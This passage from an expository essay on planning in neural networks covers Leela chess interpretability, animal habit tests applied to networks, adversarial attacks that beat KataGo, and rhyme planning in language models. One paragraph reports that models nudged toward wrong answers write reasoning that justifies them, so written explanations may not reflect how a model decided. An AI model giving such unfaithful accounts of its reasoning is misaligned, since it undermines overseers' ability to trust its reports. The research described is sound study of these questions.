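Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the network often does not play the winning move even when it represents the winning line. They studied the same network as Jenner, using the *logit lens*, which removes the contributions of all layers after a chosen point and passes what remains to the network's normal output. This gives a policy for each layer, as if the network had stopped there.

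In one example, Black can sacrifice a knight on g3, White takes it with a pawn, and Black checkmates by moving a rook to h6. The table shows the probabilities of four moves at different layers, numbered from 0.

| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on e5 | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Queen to g1, check | 1% | 23% | 49% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
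| Rook to h6 | 0% | 3% | 9% | 52% | 10% | 0% |
| Knight to g3, check (wins) | 0% | 27% | 19% | 28% | 49% | 88% |

The network initially ranks captures highest, then checks, and ranks the sacrifice highest only at the end. At layer 12 its top-ranked move is the rook move, which would be premature. Sandmann and colleagues interpret this as an ordinary attacking move along the h-file. But the same move gives mate at the end of the line, so the network may have identified the mating move before computing the order of the moves.

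Playing strength rises in a similar way. The policy read after layer 5 has a rating of 993, which rises to only 1,117 by layer 11 and then jumps to 1,356, 1,670 and 2,268 over the last three layers. The jump begins at layer 12, where the attention head that Jenner et al. identified carries information from the third move to the first. Many other things change in those layers, so the timing only suggests that the head contributes to the jump.

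### Forgotten puzzles

Reading the network layer by layer, Sandmann and colleagues also found what they call *forgotten puzzles*, in which the winning move is ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using filters like Jenner's, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. For each forgotten puzzle, they also required the network to play the rest of the line correctly when given the first move.

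In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate. The same thing happened in every other Leela network tested.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether a failure of look-ahead could explain this by repeating Jenner's experiments on these positions. By their test, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could patch. The third move's target square was again unusually important in the middle and later layers, and setting the single weight in layer 12 to zero again had a large effect in more than 10% of cases. A probe identified the third move's target with 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on their solved puzzles.

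Look-ahead still may not have been the reason an intermediate layer favoured the right move. The middle layers tend to favour checks and captures, and most of these solutions begin with one, so a layer could favour the winning move for that reason alone. The best test of this used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the winning move was still the top choice at the second-to-last layer. Setting the layer-12 weight to zero displaced the winning move in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when all the head's other weights were set to zero instead. Also zeroing the corresponding weight in a head one layer later raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a similar control.

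These are lower bounds, because the information may also pass through the network in other ways. They show that look-ahead was necessary for the intermediate answer in a substantial minority of these puzzles. For the rest, it is unclear whether the network had computed the solution or happened to favour the right kind of move.

### Caution in the last layers

The researchers suspected that the last layers prefer safe moves. To measure this, they used formulas from an old version of Stockfish that score properties of a position, such as the safety of the king. If $c(s)$ is the score for one property in position $s$, $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives the move, then the layer's preference for the property is

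$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr].$$

For example, if a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 10, its preference for king safety is $0.7 \times 20 - 0.3 \times 10 = 11$. Early and middle layers favoured attacking the opponent's king and creating threats. Late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

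Sandmann and colleagues then *steered* the network by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activity at every square, chosen to make it less sensitive to the opponent's threats. They calculated this list from ordinary game positions, not puzzles. Adding it just before the final layer recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.5%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost.

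This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but some of the improvement probably comes simply from making the network more aggressive, which will help on puzzles whose solutions are mostly aggressive. With the same steering, the network solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than uncover answers that the network had already found. The researchers found that a preference for captures, checks and sacrifices explained only part of the results.

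The general set also puts the 8,648 cases in proportion, since the published percentages imply that about 450 of its 10,000 puzzles, or between 4% and 5%, were forgotten. The share of moves affected is presumably much lower in ordinary games, where few positions contain a winning sacrifice.

A position from the BT4 study shows a similar failure in more detail. White can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move only 28.8% and ranks a pawn capture higher. Removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, raises the mating move to 91.7%. Keeping the pawn but switching off the feature that detects it raises the mating move to 90.6%. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, the pawn makes White's defence seem secure, and BT4 then gives too much weight to preserving it. This is only one position, but the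 error in it can be traced to a single feature.

### What the search would have played

Leela's policy learned to match a search, but Sandmann and colleagues ruled out that search as the source of this caution. They ran the search from Leela's training procedure on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the winning move. The network's median probability for that move was 15.9%. If these positions had come up in training, the training target would have been almost entirely on the right move. They probably never did, so the network applied a habit that works in ordinary games to positions where that habit fails.

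Searching during play corrects most of these errors. The table shows how often Leela plays the winning move in the forgotten puzzles when it can examine a given number of positions. In the second row, the search takes its priors from the second-to-last layer.

| Source of the priors | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
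| Layer before the last | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

With one position, the program solves none of the forgotten puzzles by definition, because it plays the raw policy's top-ranked move. With eight, it solves more than half. The winning move still has a high enough prior for the search to try it early, and the value network then rates the resulting position highly. Its average estimate of the chance of winning rises from 21.6% before the winning move to 75.6% after it. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network chose.

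Searching just one move ahead would therefore correct many of these mistakes, because the search would make the move using the rules of the game and evaluate the new position. The network does not do this within a single forward pass. Its low estimate before the move is also evidence against the claim that it already knows it is winning. The network represents the moves of the winning line, but its output does not reflect the line's outcome.

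### Plans that the network overrules

Whether a forgotten puzzle counts as planning depends on whether a plan must influence what the agent does. Suppose a chess player works out that a sacrifice leads to mate, then plays a safe move out of habit. Most people would say that the player planned but didn't follow the plan. Bush's definition is stricter because it requires plans to influence the agent's actions.

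In the forgotten puzzles, look-ahead raises the winning move's probability, but not enough to make it the most probable move. In one of them, setting the layer-12 weight to zero reduced that probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead therefore makes a program that samples its moves from the policy almost six times as likely to play the winning move in that position, but makes no difference to a program that always plays the most probable move. The same forward pass can thus meet or fail the simulation criterion, depending on how the program turns probabilities into a move.

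The definition combines two questions that seem better kept separate: whether the network computes a future line, and whether that line decides the move. In the solved puzzles, the answer to both is often yes, since removing the information about the third move can make the network abandon the first move. In many forgotten puzzles, the network computes the line, but the line doesn't decide the move. The mechanism is the same in both cases, but the last layers give it different weight.

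Good planning sometimes involves overruling a plan. A player might reject a sacrifice after noticing a defence, or because long calculations often contain mistakes. The network's preference for safe moves may be reasonable on average for the second reason, since its look-ahead is weak beyond a few moves, most possible sacrifices just lose a piece, and the last layer makes the policy much stronger overall. But nothing suggests that the network rejects the winning line because it has detected a flaw in it. The search and the value network both rate the line favourably once it is examined, and changing a general preference for safety often reverses the choice.

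This makes the network's behaviour harder to predict from its mechanism. The network can look ahead to a mating sacrifice and still play a quiet move, so someone who knew only about the look-ahead circuit would predict the wrong move. The quiet move also doesn't show that the network failed to look ahead. Tests that change the task and observe the behaviour have the same problem, because a wrong move can come from a missing plan or from a plan overridden by a habit.

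## Changing the goal, the rules or the opponent

A habit and a fresh plan usually lead to the same move when the situation resembles training. If the situation later changes, they should lead to different moves, because a planner can account for the change, while a habit still reflects what used to work. Psychologists base their main tests for planning in animals on this difference, and researchers have given one of those tests to neural networks. Game programs face a harsher test when an opponent trains specifically to find positions they misjudge.

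### Devaluing an outcome

*Outcome devaluation* tests for habits in rats by making a food unappealing and seeing whether the rat still presses a lever for it. A careful version uses two levers that deliver pellets of different flavours. Experimenters make only one flavour unappealing, then let the rat press either lever but deliver no food. A rat that predicts what each lever yields should avoid the one for that flavour. If the rat instead relies on a stored value for each lever, it should press both about equally, because it has had no chance to update those values.

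In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) explain that the second lever controls for a general loss of motivation, which would reduce pressing on both levers. They also report that animals pass the test early in training but can fail it after extensive practice. Practice can apparently turn a planned action into a habit, and sceptics think distillation does roughly the same to a search.

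Changing the goal cannot show whether AlphaZero's raw policy looks ahead, because the network's input describes the position but not the goal. If giving checkmate now lost the game, the network would still favor moves that lead to checkmate. The full program would do somewhat better if its programmers changed the rules that its search uses. The search would then avoid any checkmate it reached, but the network would still steer it toward positions that were good under the old rules.

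### The two-step task

Devaluation is hard to repeat many times with the same subject. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the *two-step task* in 2011 to separate habit from planning over hundreds of choices. On each trial the subject chooses action A or action B. Action A usually leads to state *a* and action B to state *b*, but each action leads to the other state on 30% of trials. The subject then makes a second choice, which may be rewarded. The chances of reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the subject has to keep learning (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016, *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*).

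Trials in which a rare transition leads to a reward are the most informative. Suppose the subject chooses A, ends up in *b* and is rewarded there. A model-free learner reinforces the action it took, so it tends to choose A again. A planner raises its estimate of *b*'s value and switches to B, the action that usually leads there.

The numbers are easiest to follow in a simplified version by Akam and colleagues, in which common transitions have a probability of 80% and there is no second choice. Suppose that every value starts at 0.5 and that an outcome moves the relevant value to 0.7 after a reward or 0.3 after none. The model-free learner updates the value of A directly. The planner updates the value of the state it reached and then computes

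$$Q(A) = 0.8\,V(a) + 0.2\,V(b), \qquad Q(B) = 0.2\,V(a) + 0.8\,V(b).$$

| After choosing A | Model-free: A, B | Model-free choice | Planner: A, B | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.70, 0.50 | Stay with A | 0.66, 0.54 | Stay with A |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.30, 0.50 | Switch to B | 0.34, 0.46 | Switch to B |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.70, 0.50 | Stay with A | 0.54, 0.66 | Switch to B |
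| Rare transition, no reward | 0.30, 0.50 | Switch to B | 0.46, 0.34 | Stay with A |

Researchers look at how often the subject repeats its first choice. A model-free learner's tendency to repeat depends only on the reward, whereas a planner is more likely to repeat a rewarded choice after a common transition and less likely to after a rare one.

Subjects gain little from planning in the original task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner and a simple model-free agent each earned a reward on about 56% of trials, compared with 50% for random choices. In the simplified version, one state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. The planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials in this version, and the model-free agent on 59.4%.

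### Habits that produce the planner's pattern

Making the task more rewarding for planners also makes it easier to mistake a habit for a plan. Akam and colleagues found that even the simple model-free agent, which ignores transitions, showed the planner's pattern in the simplified version of the task.

This happens because when the agent already has a strong preference, that preference is usually correct. Trials end in either a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one 80% of the time after a correct choice, but only 20% of the time after a wrong one. Those two outcomes therefore tend to occur when the agent was going to repeat its choice anyway. Adding whether the previous choice was correct to the analysis removes this false signal.

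A second problem, which the correction does not solve, is that an agent can learn a more sophisticated habit. Akam and colleagues built two agents of this kind. The first, called *reward-as-cue*, follows four fixed rules: after a reward in *a* or no reward in *b*, choose A, and after a reward in *b* or no reward in *a*, choose B. These rules reproduce the planner's column of the table exactly. The agent uses the last outcome as a signal for which action to choose, without predicting where that action will lead.

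Except when the states swap, the last outcome indicates the better state 80% of the time, so a reward-as-cue agent takes the right action equally often. The right action earns a reward with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and the wrong one with probability 0.32, so the agent should be rewarded on about 61% of trials. This is better than simple model-free learning but worse than planning. The agent is easy to tell from a planner because its choice depends only on the most recent trial, while a planner's estimates combine many trials.

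The second agent, *latent-state*, is much harder to detect. It assumes that the world is always in one of two hidden conditions, one in which *a* is the better state and one in which *b* is. After each trial it updates the probability of each condition. For example, if both are equally likely and the agent receives a reward in *a*, the probability that *a* is better rises to 0.8, before a small adjustment for a possible swap. The agent then follows a fixed rule, choosing A if *a* is probably better and B otherwise.

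The latent-state agent earned about as much as the planner, and its choices depended on earlier trials in a similar way. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting both models to the choices, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, while a person typically does about 200 trials. They do not conclude that people solve the task by habit, because experimenters usually explain its structure to human subjects, who then get too little practice to discover the shortcut. Animals and neural networks get far more practice.

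### A recurrent network on the same task

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System*, trained a recurrent network of 48 LSTM units on a version of the task in which common transitions occurred 80% of the time. The better state gave a reward on 90% of visits and the other state on 10%, with a small chance that these probabilities would swap before each trial. The network learned by a standard model-free method over 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each, and at each step it received its last action and reward as inputs.

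The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new episodes. It still adapted when the rewards swapped, because its memory carried information from one trial to the next. Its choices showed the planner's pattern, and its errors in predicting reward closely matched those of a planning algorithm ($r^2 = 0.89$). A model-free algorithm's errors had no relation to the network's after the researchers removed the part that the planning algorithm explained.

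This match does not rule out the latent-state habit, because the planning algorithm in the comparison also tracked which of the two states was currently better, which is what the latent-state agent bases its choices on. In an earlier paper, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), the group found the planner's pattern in a similar network and wrote that they suspected the network produced it without planning, in the way Akam and colleagues describe.

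Later evidence supports that suspicion. In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) trained recurrent networks on the task and fitted several models to the networks' choices. Planning and latent-state models both fitted well overall, but only the latent-state model correctly predicted how the networks' choice probabilities changed from trial to trial. With more training, the networks' internal activity resembled the latent-state strategy more closely.

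Akam and colleagues suggest making the habit harder to learn by occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A leads mostly to *b*. After a reward in *a*, the right action is then sometimes A and sometimes B. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* reports an experiment with this design. The reversals make the shortcut more complicated but not impossible, because there are four hidden conditions, each with one right action, and a network trained on thousands of reversals could learn all four. The test is most informative when the agent has never practised the reversal.

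### The successor representation

Some agents adapt immediately to a reward they have never practised with, yet still do not simulate anything when they choose. They use the *successor representation*, which stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state in the future. If the agent starts in state $s$, its expected number of visits to state $s'$, with later visits discounted by $\gamma$ per step, is

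$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s') \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right],$$

and the value of the starting state is

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s'),$$

where $R(s')$ is the reward in state $s'$. The agent learns $M$ and $R$ separately, so a change in $R$ affects all the values at once.

An agent starts in the first of three rooms in a row. It can leave at once for a reward of 5 or walk through room 2 to room 3, which contains a reward of 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the stored discounted visits to the three rooms are (1, 0.9, 0.81) if it walks on. Walking on is therefore worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, which is more than 5, so the agent walks on.

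Now suppose the experimenters place the agent directly in room 3, where it finds that the reward has fallen to 4. Back in room 1, it multiplies the same stored visits by the new reward, gets 0.81 × 4 = 3.24, and takes the payment of 5, so it passes a devaluation test.

Suppose instead that the reward stays at 10 but the experimenters place the agent in room 2, where it finds the door to room 3 locked. The agent can correct its stored visits for room 2 to (0, 1, 0), but its stored visits for room 1 still include 0.81 visits to room 3. In room 1, it therefore values walking on at 8.1 and walks into a dead end. A planner would combine the facts that room 1 leads to room 2 and that room 2 no longer leads to room 3, and would take the reward of 5.

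| What the agent has discovered | Stored value of walking on | Successor representation | Planning with an updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| The reward in room 3 is now 4 | 8.1 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| The door between rooms 2 and 3 is locked | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |

Devaluation can therefore show whether an agent predicts outcomes or relies on stored values, but not whether its predictions are stored or freshly computed. To distinguish stored predictions from fresh ones, experimenters have to change a transition some way ahead and test the agent before it has retraced the whole route. The successor representation arguably counts as a world model because it contains information about the future, but it describes the states the agent used to reach under its old policy.

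### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Go programs can be tested against a new kind of opponent while the rules and the goal stay the same. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing itself, as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the weights.

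In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs, and it beats KataGo only by exploiting this misjudgment.

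| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw policy) | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The last two figures are uncertain by 10 points or more in either direction, but they leave little doubt that KataGo remains vulnerable. In work that Wang, Gleave and colleagues cite, Timbers and colleagues trained a similar attacker against a copy of AlphaZero. The attacker won 90% of games against the copy's raw policy and 65% when the copy searched 800 positions.

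Better judgment by KataGo explains only part of the decline in the adversary's win rate. The adversary predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo were not searching, and these predictions become less accurate as KataGo searches more. To isolate the effect of search on KataGo's judgment, a Go expert on the team selected ten positions from games KataGo lost, each at its last chance to save itself. With its original search of 1,600 positions, KataGo chose the wrong move in all ten. It chose correctly in two when it searched 5,000 positions, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000.

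### Errors that search inherits

Search needed so many positions because it relies on the network for both its priors and its value estimates. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, it gives a low prior to the saving move and a high value to every line that stops before the capture. The search can detect the danger only by following the right line all the way to the capture, past many alternatives that the network rates just as highly.

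By contrast, a very short search corrected more than half of Leela's forgotten puzzles, because the value network correctly evaluated the position after the winning move. Search can quickly correct a bad choice of move if the evaluation is sound, but takes far longer when the evaluation has the same error as the policy.

The adversary also learned to exploit this. After it had trained against stronger searches, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 when an earlier version played against a weaker search. In five positions from games that KataGo lost while searching a million positions per move, it still chose a losing move when the researchers let it search a billion.

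Training on the attack does not solve the problem either. After KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, the program stopped losing to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against this version and two others. They made one by alternating, for nine rounds, between training KataGo to defend itself and training an adversary to break the defence. They made the other by replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer.

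| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo after practice on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program, against a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and the same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer version | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks used rings, which differed in size and in the arrangement of the stones inside them. These differences matter little to a human defender, but KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general principle. The attack also worked on the transformer, which suggests that the architecture was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the self-play training, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never encounter the positions that would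 correct its mistake.

The third and fourth rows show that the value of search depends heavily on the attack. Searching eight times as many positions almost eliminated one weakness, but others remained even with much longer searches.

KataGo uses search, and Carlsmith counts AlphaZero, which works the same way, as an agentic planner. Yet an unfamiliar opponent can beat KataGo nearly every time, so a raw policy's failure against such an opponent cannot show that the policy does not plan.

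### The card-game study

In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) compared players with and without search in Legends of Code and Magic, a game in which opponents hide their cards. The reigning champion, ByteRL, chooses each move with a recurrent network and no search. Rubin's agent considers many plans for its whole turn and guesses various hands the opponent might hold. It simulates one reply for each guess, scores the result with a value network, and picks the plan with the best average.

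Rubin trained an attacker against a frozen copy of each agent until the attacker stopped improving. The attacker eventually won 90.1% of its games against ByteRL. It won 61.9% against the searching agent when that agent guessed 16 hands and 69.3% when that agent guessed 64.

These results are consistent with the Go experiments, in which search made a player harder to exploit but did not make it safe. The card-game results are weaker evidence about the effect of search, because Rubin's agent used different networks from ByteRL's and knew which cards were in the attacker's deck. Rubin did not isolate the effect by training an attacker against the same agent with search switched off. There was only one training run per defender, so the higher figure for 64 hands may be due to chance.

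Rubin did compare the agent's ordinary playing strength with and without search. Against ByteRL, one version won 26.8% of its games without search and 51.35% with it.

### Interpreting success and failure

Each kind of change distinguishes some mechanisms from each other, but not all of them. The next table assumes that the agent can observe the change but has not yet practised choosing actions under it.

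| Change after training | Stored values | Latent-state habit | Successor representation | Planning with an updated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards swap, as they often did in training | Adapts slowly | Adapts quickly | Adapts quickly | Adapts quickly |
| An outcome loses its value for the first time | Fails | Fails | Adapts quickly | Adapts quickly |
| A distant transition changes for the first time | Fails | Fails | Fails | Adapts quickly |

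An opponent like the adversary used against KataGo does not fit in this table, because it changes neither the goal nor the rules. It tests whether a player evaluates unfamiliar positions accurately, and a player that plans may evaluate them as poorly as one that acts from habit.

Success on the last row is the best behavioural evidence for planning, but only if the change is new to the agent. Training on enough variation can make a new situation familiar, as with the reversals in the two-step task. A simple rule, such as finding the uncovered block in Blocks World, can also work far outside the training range.

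Failure has even more possible causes. The Sokoban agent that failed on a 40×40 level still had a working planning circuit, and Leela sometimes represents a winning line but plays a different move. A planner may also have an outdated model or an evaluation that doesn't fit the new situation, which is why, in experiments by Hamrick and colleagues, search only partly made up for the loss of performance in unfamiliar mazes.

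Researchers can narrow down these explanations by changing the situation and examining the network's internals at the same time. Bush and colleagues did this on a small scale by changing the walls during a game of Sokoban. It is hard to say how new that change was to the agent. Walls had never moved during its training games, but it had trained on many wall layouts, so it may have processed the altered layout as it would any other level.

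## Language models that search in text

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) per forward pass, and each token becomes part of the input to the next pass. If the model writes that a capture would lose the queen, later passes can take this into account. A model that reasons in writing therefore falls between a raw policy and a program with a built-in search. No outside program controls what it examines, but it can perform many more steps in sequence than one pass allows.

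### One search outside the model and one inside

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, tried both arrangements with closely related models. They started with MAV, a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer. It has the architecture of Google's Gemini models, but they trained it only on text about chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting position), Connect Four and Hex. The chess data contained 3.1 billion positions and 54.3 billion move evaluations, usually from one second of Stockfish analysis per position.

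Given a position, MAV lists legal moves, writes each move's chance of winning as one of 64 levels, and names the best move. It can also write out the position that follows a move, so it serves as policy, value function and world model. Even on randomly generated positions unlike those in real games, it wrote the next position correctly 99.6% of the time.

Even without search, MAV outputs evaluations of moves before it selects one, so it is not quite a raw policy. But its training data listed the moves in random order, which encourages the model to evaluate each one independently.

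In the *external search*, an ordinary MCTS program selects which line to extend and gets the next position, the legal moves and their values from MAV. In chess, the search never uses the actual rules.

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess Elo | Gain over no search | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | | |
| 100 | 2,988 | 65 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3,088 | 165 | 114 seconds |
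| 500 | 3,131 | 208 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 234 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | 286 | 729 seconds |

By these ratings, MAV without search would score about 16% against the version with 2,000 simulations. The absolute figures are rough because the scale is anchored to ratings of chess programs in fast games, which a player that takes twelve minutes per move could not play. The 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues rated 2,926 in the same tournament but 2,299 on another scale.

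For the *internal search*, Schultz and colleagues trained MAV to write out the search as text. They built trees of positions with Stockfish's evaluations, converted each tree into a long text, and fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 40% search text and 60% data of the kind it was originally trained on. The prompt sets the tree's depth and breadth (the number of moves to examine at each position). The model then writes the positions, evaluates them, passes the values back up the tree and names a move, without an outside program to track the search.

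Suppose the model first gives move A a 60% chance of winning and move B 55%. It then writes out the position after each move and rates the opponent's replies. The best reply to A leaves the player with a 30% chance, and the best reply to B leaves 52%, so the model switches to B. In a real example from the paper, MAV initially rated a move to d6 highest, but after writing out three lines one step further, it found a capture on g6, the only winning move.

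Strength rose steadily with the amount of search text, up to a breadth of 4 and a depth of 2. A full tree of that size has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 positions, far fewer than the external search examined. Longer searches have to fit into the model's context, the amount of text it can read at once. The internal search is also less flexible than MCTS, because the prompt fixes the shape of the tree in advance. The model followed that shape in 99.6% of about 6,000 positions.

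Moving the search inside the model also brought back the aimless play in won positions that Ruoss and colleagues had seen, because the search text did not include the quickest wins. Schultz and colleagues stopped these games once one side had an advantage worth 12 pawns, which makes the internal and external results hard to compare. The experiment shows that a model can learn to run a useful search by itself, but it does not show that internal search is as good as external search.

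Schultz and colleagues train their model on text that includes the positions, replies and evaluations from the search, whereas AlphaZero's training targets keep only a summary of its search. The model therefore learns to reproduce the search procedure, which takes computation at every move.

### Learning what to write

Models that deliberate about general questions can learn partly by trial and error. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, is an early example of a *reasoning model*, which writes a long *chain of thought* before it answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* explains that OpenAI fine-tuned o1 on written reasoning and optimised its chain of thought with reinforcement learning. This lets the model spend longer on a question.

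In a common form of this training, the model writes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. Let $r_i$ be 1 if attempt $i$ ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar r$ be the average over all the attempts. Training then adjusts the probability of every token in attempt $i$ in proportion to

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r.$$

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward $\bar r$ is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Nobody has to mark the individual steps. If right attempts include checking a result or abandoning a bad approach more often than wrong ones do, the model will do these things more often. Its deliberation will also tend to lengthen if longer attempts succeed more often.

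This training resembles expert iteration because it moves the network toward what a slow process found. However, the rewarded text includes the deliberation, so the model gets better at choosing what to think about next but still has to deliberate before answering. Thinker, the Sokoban agent that learned which futures to imagine, is a closer parallel. To complete AlphaZero's loop, developers would have to train the model to immediately give the answer it had reached after deliberating.

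A reasoning model meets the thinking-time criterion when a longer chain of thought produces a better answer with the same weights. It can also meet the criterion of lasting improvement while its earlier reasoning stays in its context, but the improvement does not carry over to a new conversation without that text.

Neither criterion requires the text to describe possible futures. The extra tokens might help with arithmetic, or switch the model to a more careful way of working, like the change of habit in Hanna and Corrado's corridor. In the board-game search, however, the model writes out future positions, which makes simulation much more plausible. One could test this by changing an evaluation halfway through the tree and checking whether the model then chooses a different move.

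Such a test is necessary because a written explanation may have little to do with how a model reached its answer. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models nudged toward wrong answers often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. Maar and colleagues infer that such a model internally represents the answer before it writes the reasoning. If so, the model is planning its text, but the plan is in its internal activity and the written steps result from it.

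### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming verse is a convenient place to look for such hidden plans because the last word of a line has to rhyme with a word that came much earlier. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known example in 2025 in the company's interpretability series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, with a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

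Lindsey and colleagues broke the model's activity down into features and found that those for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model considered possible rhymes in advance rather than writing most of the line and then looking for one. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", which sets up the comparison.

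They then suppressed the features for "rabbit", and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, usually changing the rest of the line to fit. In a test that varied where they intervened, changing the features had an effect only at the line break.

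This meets the simulation criterion in a weak sense, because a representation of a later word helps determine the current one. The suppression result is better evidence of how the model normally writes than the injection result, because an injected word could steer the line even if the model rarely formed such plans itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some of the features. The model also represented two candidate words at once, but this does not show that it compared the lines each would produce.

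Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, generalized the example into a definition of planning. A model plans if its internal representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and a context that leads to it. This definition excludes many cases in which a probe can detect a future word. For instance, a model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" before it writes "is", but it can write "is" without representing the city.

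Researchers tested Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on sentences such as a description of someone who handles financial records, where the model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the largest model they analysed in detail, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" when it was needed. Switching off the "accountant" features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely in cases the model had got wrong. These features might promote "an" directly, so the researchers repeated the test with the model's other features frozen. The effect became much weaker, which suggests that the features for the planned word act mostly through intermediate features that select the article.

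The evidence that language models plan more than one word ahead is mixed. Hanna and Ameisen found that when the Qwen models wrote rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme early but seldom used it to shape the words leading up to it. Maar and colleagues found stronger evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference in activity between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added it to the model's activity at a single token near the end of a new first line. The models then usually switched to the other rhyme, and the words leading up to it often changed too. In one example, a line that had ended in "sing" became one about being "bathed in a golden light".

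An intervention on the last word of the first line may change only the sound that the model later attends to, without changing any plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found some support for this explanation. They could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of more than ten sizes, but activation patching showed that only Google's Gemma-3-27B depended on that information. In that model, control over the rhyme passed from the first line's last word to the line break at around layer 30. The altered middle words in Maar and colleagues' work still suggest some preparation for the rhyme, though perhaps without a separate plan stored at the line break.

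### How much fits into one pass

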